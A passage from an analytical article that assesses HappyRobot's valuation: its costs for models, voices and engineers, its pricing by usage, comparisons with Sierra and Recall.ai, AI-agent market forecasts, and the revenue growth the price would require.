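HappyRobot can reduce these costs by building parts itself. Peña told FreightWaves that the company's team built most of the models it runs and that it "does not depend on third-party providers". The second claim goes too far, since customers can choose outside suppliers' language models, and HappyRobot's *ElevenLabs Pricing in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the platform uses ElevenLabs' voices. Some of HappyRobot's revenue therefore goes to companies that also sell competing tools. HappyRobot also has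 to pay researchers to train its own models and rent computers to run them.

HappyRobot's price could also fall. Retell AI, which sells tools for building voice agents, advertises rates as low as 5 cents a minute to large customers. That rate may exclude some of the costs in the table, and HappyRobot also supplies workflows and engineers. But if customers negotiated HappyRobot down to 5 cents a minute for simple calls, even the cheap set-up would leave only 44% of revenue after costs.

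HappyRobot also has to pay deployment engineers, and its advertisement for the job in Madrid offers $120,000 to $180,000 a year. If it employed 60 of them at an average of $150,000, their pay would total $9 million, which is 18% of $50 million in revenue or 9% of $100 million. If models, voices and phone lines took another 30%, the gross margin at $50 million in revenue would be 52%.

HappyRobot could also report a gross margin of 70% for the same business by counting the engineers as a sales expense. Companies have some freedom in how they classify engineers' costs, particularly when the engineers work on pilots before a customer has signed. An investor comparing HappyRobot's margin with another company's would need to know how each classifies its engineers.

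### Charging for usage or for results

HappyRobot appears to charge mainly for usage under negotiated contracts. Sacra thought prices probably depended on volume or on the number of active agents. Ybáñez says an enterprise contract covers the voice components and the engineers' work at a fixed rate per minute. Tewari describes credits that the agents use up as they transcribe, think and speak. These accounts are consistent if customers buy credits in advance, though HappyRobot doesn't publish its enterprise terms.

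At a fixed rate, HappyRobot keeps the savings when models get cheaper, at least until the contract is renewed, but it also bears the extra cost if a customer's calls need a more expensive model. If the number of credits depends on the model used, the customer bears more of that cost. In both cases revenue falls when customers have less work for the agents, so a freight slump could reduce it even if no customer left. This makes the revenue somewhat less predictable than revenue from fixed monthly subscriptions.

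Some competitors charge for results instead. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents each time its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves an enquiry, according to Stripe, which handles the billing. An enquiry counts as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't ask for more help after Fin's last answer.

Under that arrangement, the supplier's margin depends on how many enquiries the agent resolves. If each enquiry costs the supplier 30 cents to handle, 100 enquiries cost $30. If the agent resolves 70 of them, the supplier earns $69.30 and has a margin of 57%. If it resolves only 40, revenue falls to $39.60 and the margin to 24%. HappyRobot's average resolution rate of 70% in customer care would make this pricing profitable, but early deployments in a new industry could lose money. Charging for usage protects HappyRobot from those losses, but the customer then pays for calls that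 fail.

### What investors pay for similar companies

Reliable revenue multiples for private companies are hard to find, and the best available ones don't come from the same month as HappyRobot's round. JD Supra's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* (2025), which presents Fenwick's data, puts AI companies at 20 times revenue and other companies at 8 times. HappyRobot's multiple would be slightly above the AI figure if its revenue were $50 million and well below it if its revenue were $100 million.

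Sierra, the customer-service company, is closer to HappyRobot's business. Investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025. That is about 67 times its annual recurring revenue in February 2026, which Contrary Research, a firm that profiles private technology companies, puts at $150 million. Sierra presumably had less revenue in September, so the multiple would have been even higher then.

At the other end, Sacra's *Recall.ai at $31M/year growing 211% YoY* (2026) covers a company that sells software for recording online meetings. Investors valued the company at $250 million in September 2025, about 12.8 times its estimated recurring revenue. Recall.ai's revenue roughly tripled in the year to January 2026, while HappyRobot's grew fivefold in eleven months. But Recall.ai sells a component to other software companies and probably needs far fewer engineers at customers' offices than HappyRobot.

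On these comparisons, HappyRobot's price is ordinary for a fast-growing AI company. Its valuation before the new cash was about 1.6 times the $652.5 million median for Series C rounds in Cooley's report, but that median is erratic and was only $285 million a quarter earlier. All of these figures come from prices that investors agreed to, and those investors may all be overpaying. People who paid a multiple of 12 or 24 could therefore lose money even if that multiple is normal for the market in 2026.

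### The $295 billion forecast

Lazarus writes that the market for enterprise AI agents should approach $295 billion by 2035 but doesn't say who made the forecast. The closest forecast to this is in Precedence Research's *Agentic AI Market Size to Reach USD 199.05 Billion by 2034* (2025). It assumes growth of 43.84% a year, which would bring the total to about $286 billion in 2035. A later edition could well be the source of the $295 billion figure, but Lazarus's article doesn't confirm this.

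The Precedence release gives two market sizes for 2025, $7.55 billion and $10.86 billion. A year's growth at 43.84% would turn the first into the second, so $10.86 billion is probably the 2026 figure, listed under the wrong year.

Other research firms expect much less. Global Market Insights' *AI Agents Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) forecasts $126 billion by 2035, and Roots Analysis' *AI Agents Market* (2026) forecasts $221 billion. Mathur's *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast 2035* forecasts $142 billion for enterprise agents alone. Gartner's (2025) best case is more than $450 billion, but it counts agents inside ordinary business software, so much of that money would go to companies like Salesforce for products they already sell.

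The forecasts from Precedence, Global Market Insights, Roots Analysis and Mathur all imply a market of roughly $30 billion to $50 billion in 2030 at their stated growth rates. Deloitte's average of several estimates is $35 billion. These figures are plausible given that S&P Global (2025) projects $103 billion for all generative AI software in 2029. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the five years after 2030, when small differences in the growth rate compound. The market would have to grow 53% a year to get from Deloitte's $35 billion in 2030 to $295 billion in 2035, faster than the 42% a year that Deloitte's figures imply before 2030.

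Global Market Insights has also lowered its forecast for annual growth, from 38.5% in an earlier edition to 27%. The earlier edition's figures are inconsistent, since $7.7 billion growing at 38.5% a year from 2025 would reach about $144 billion in 2034, not the published $105.6 billion.

The valuation hardly depends on which forecast is right, because annual revenue of $500 million would be 0.4% of the lowest 2035 figure and 0.2% of $295 billion. The forecasts support the claim that companies will probably spend a lot more on agents than they do now, but they don't indicate how much of that money will go to HappyRobot or how much profit it will make.

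The $26 billion that Acharya and colleagues estimated for outsourced logistics work is more useful because it measures spending on jobs HappyRobot already does. But HappyRobot can't collect all of it if customers buy agents to save money. If agents cut the cost by 75%, as HappyRobot advertises, all suppliers combined would receive $6.5 billion for the same work. HappyRobot would then need nearly 8% of the market to reach $500 million in revenue, which is possible but much harder than winning 0.2%. This is a good reason for HappyRobot to expand outside freight.

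### The growth and margin that would justify the price

Investors in risky companies need high returns from the successes to make up for the failures. If the Series C investors want 25% a year for five years, their shares would have to roughly triple in value by 2031. If later funding rounds also reduced their stake by a fifth, HappyRobot would have to be worth about $4.6 billion.

The revenue needed to reach that value depends on the gross margin. The table uses an assumed 2031 valuation of $10 for each dollar of annual gross profit. At an 80% gross margin, that is 8 times revenue, the same as Fenwick's 2025 figure for companies outside AI.

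| Gross margin in 2031 | Revenue needed in 2031 | Yearly growth needed from $50 million | Yearly growth needed from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $570 million | 63% | 42% |
| 65% | $700 million | 70% | 48% |
| 50% | $920 million | 79% | 56% |

All of these growth rates are far below the 400% of the past eleven months, but HappyRobot would have to sustain them for five years, and each percentage point would require more new business as revenue grew. Existing customers could supply much of the growth. If net dollar retention stayed at 150%, revenue from today's customers would grow to 7.6 times its current level by 2031, from $50 million to $380 million or from $100 million to $760 million. If retention fell to 120%, which would still be good, the totals would be about $125 million and $250 million.

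The price is reasonable if HappyRobot's revenue is already near $100 million and its gross margin is at least 65%. It would then need to grow by 48% a year, and existing customers could provide a large part of that growth by using its agents in more parts of their businesses. If revenue is $50 million and the margin is 50%, it would need to grow by 79% a year. Much of that growth would have to come from energy companies, insurers and banks that aren't yet customers, and HappyRobot would have to serve them without hiring engineers as fast as it adds revenue.
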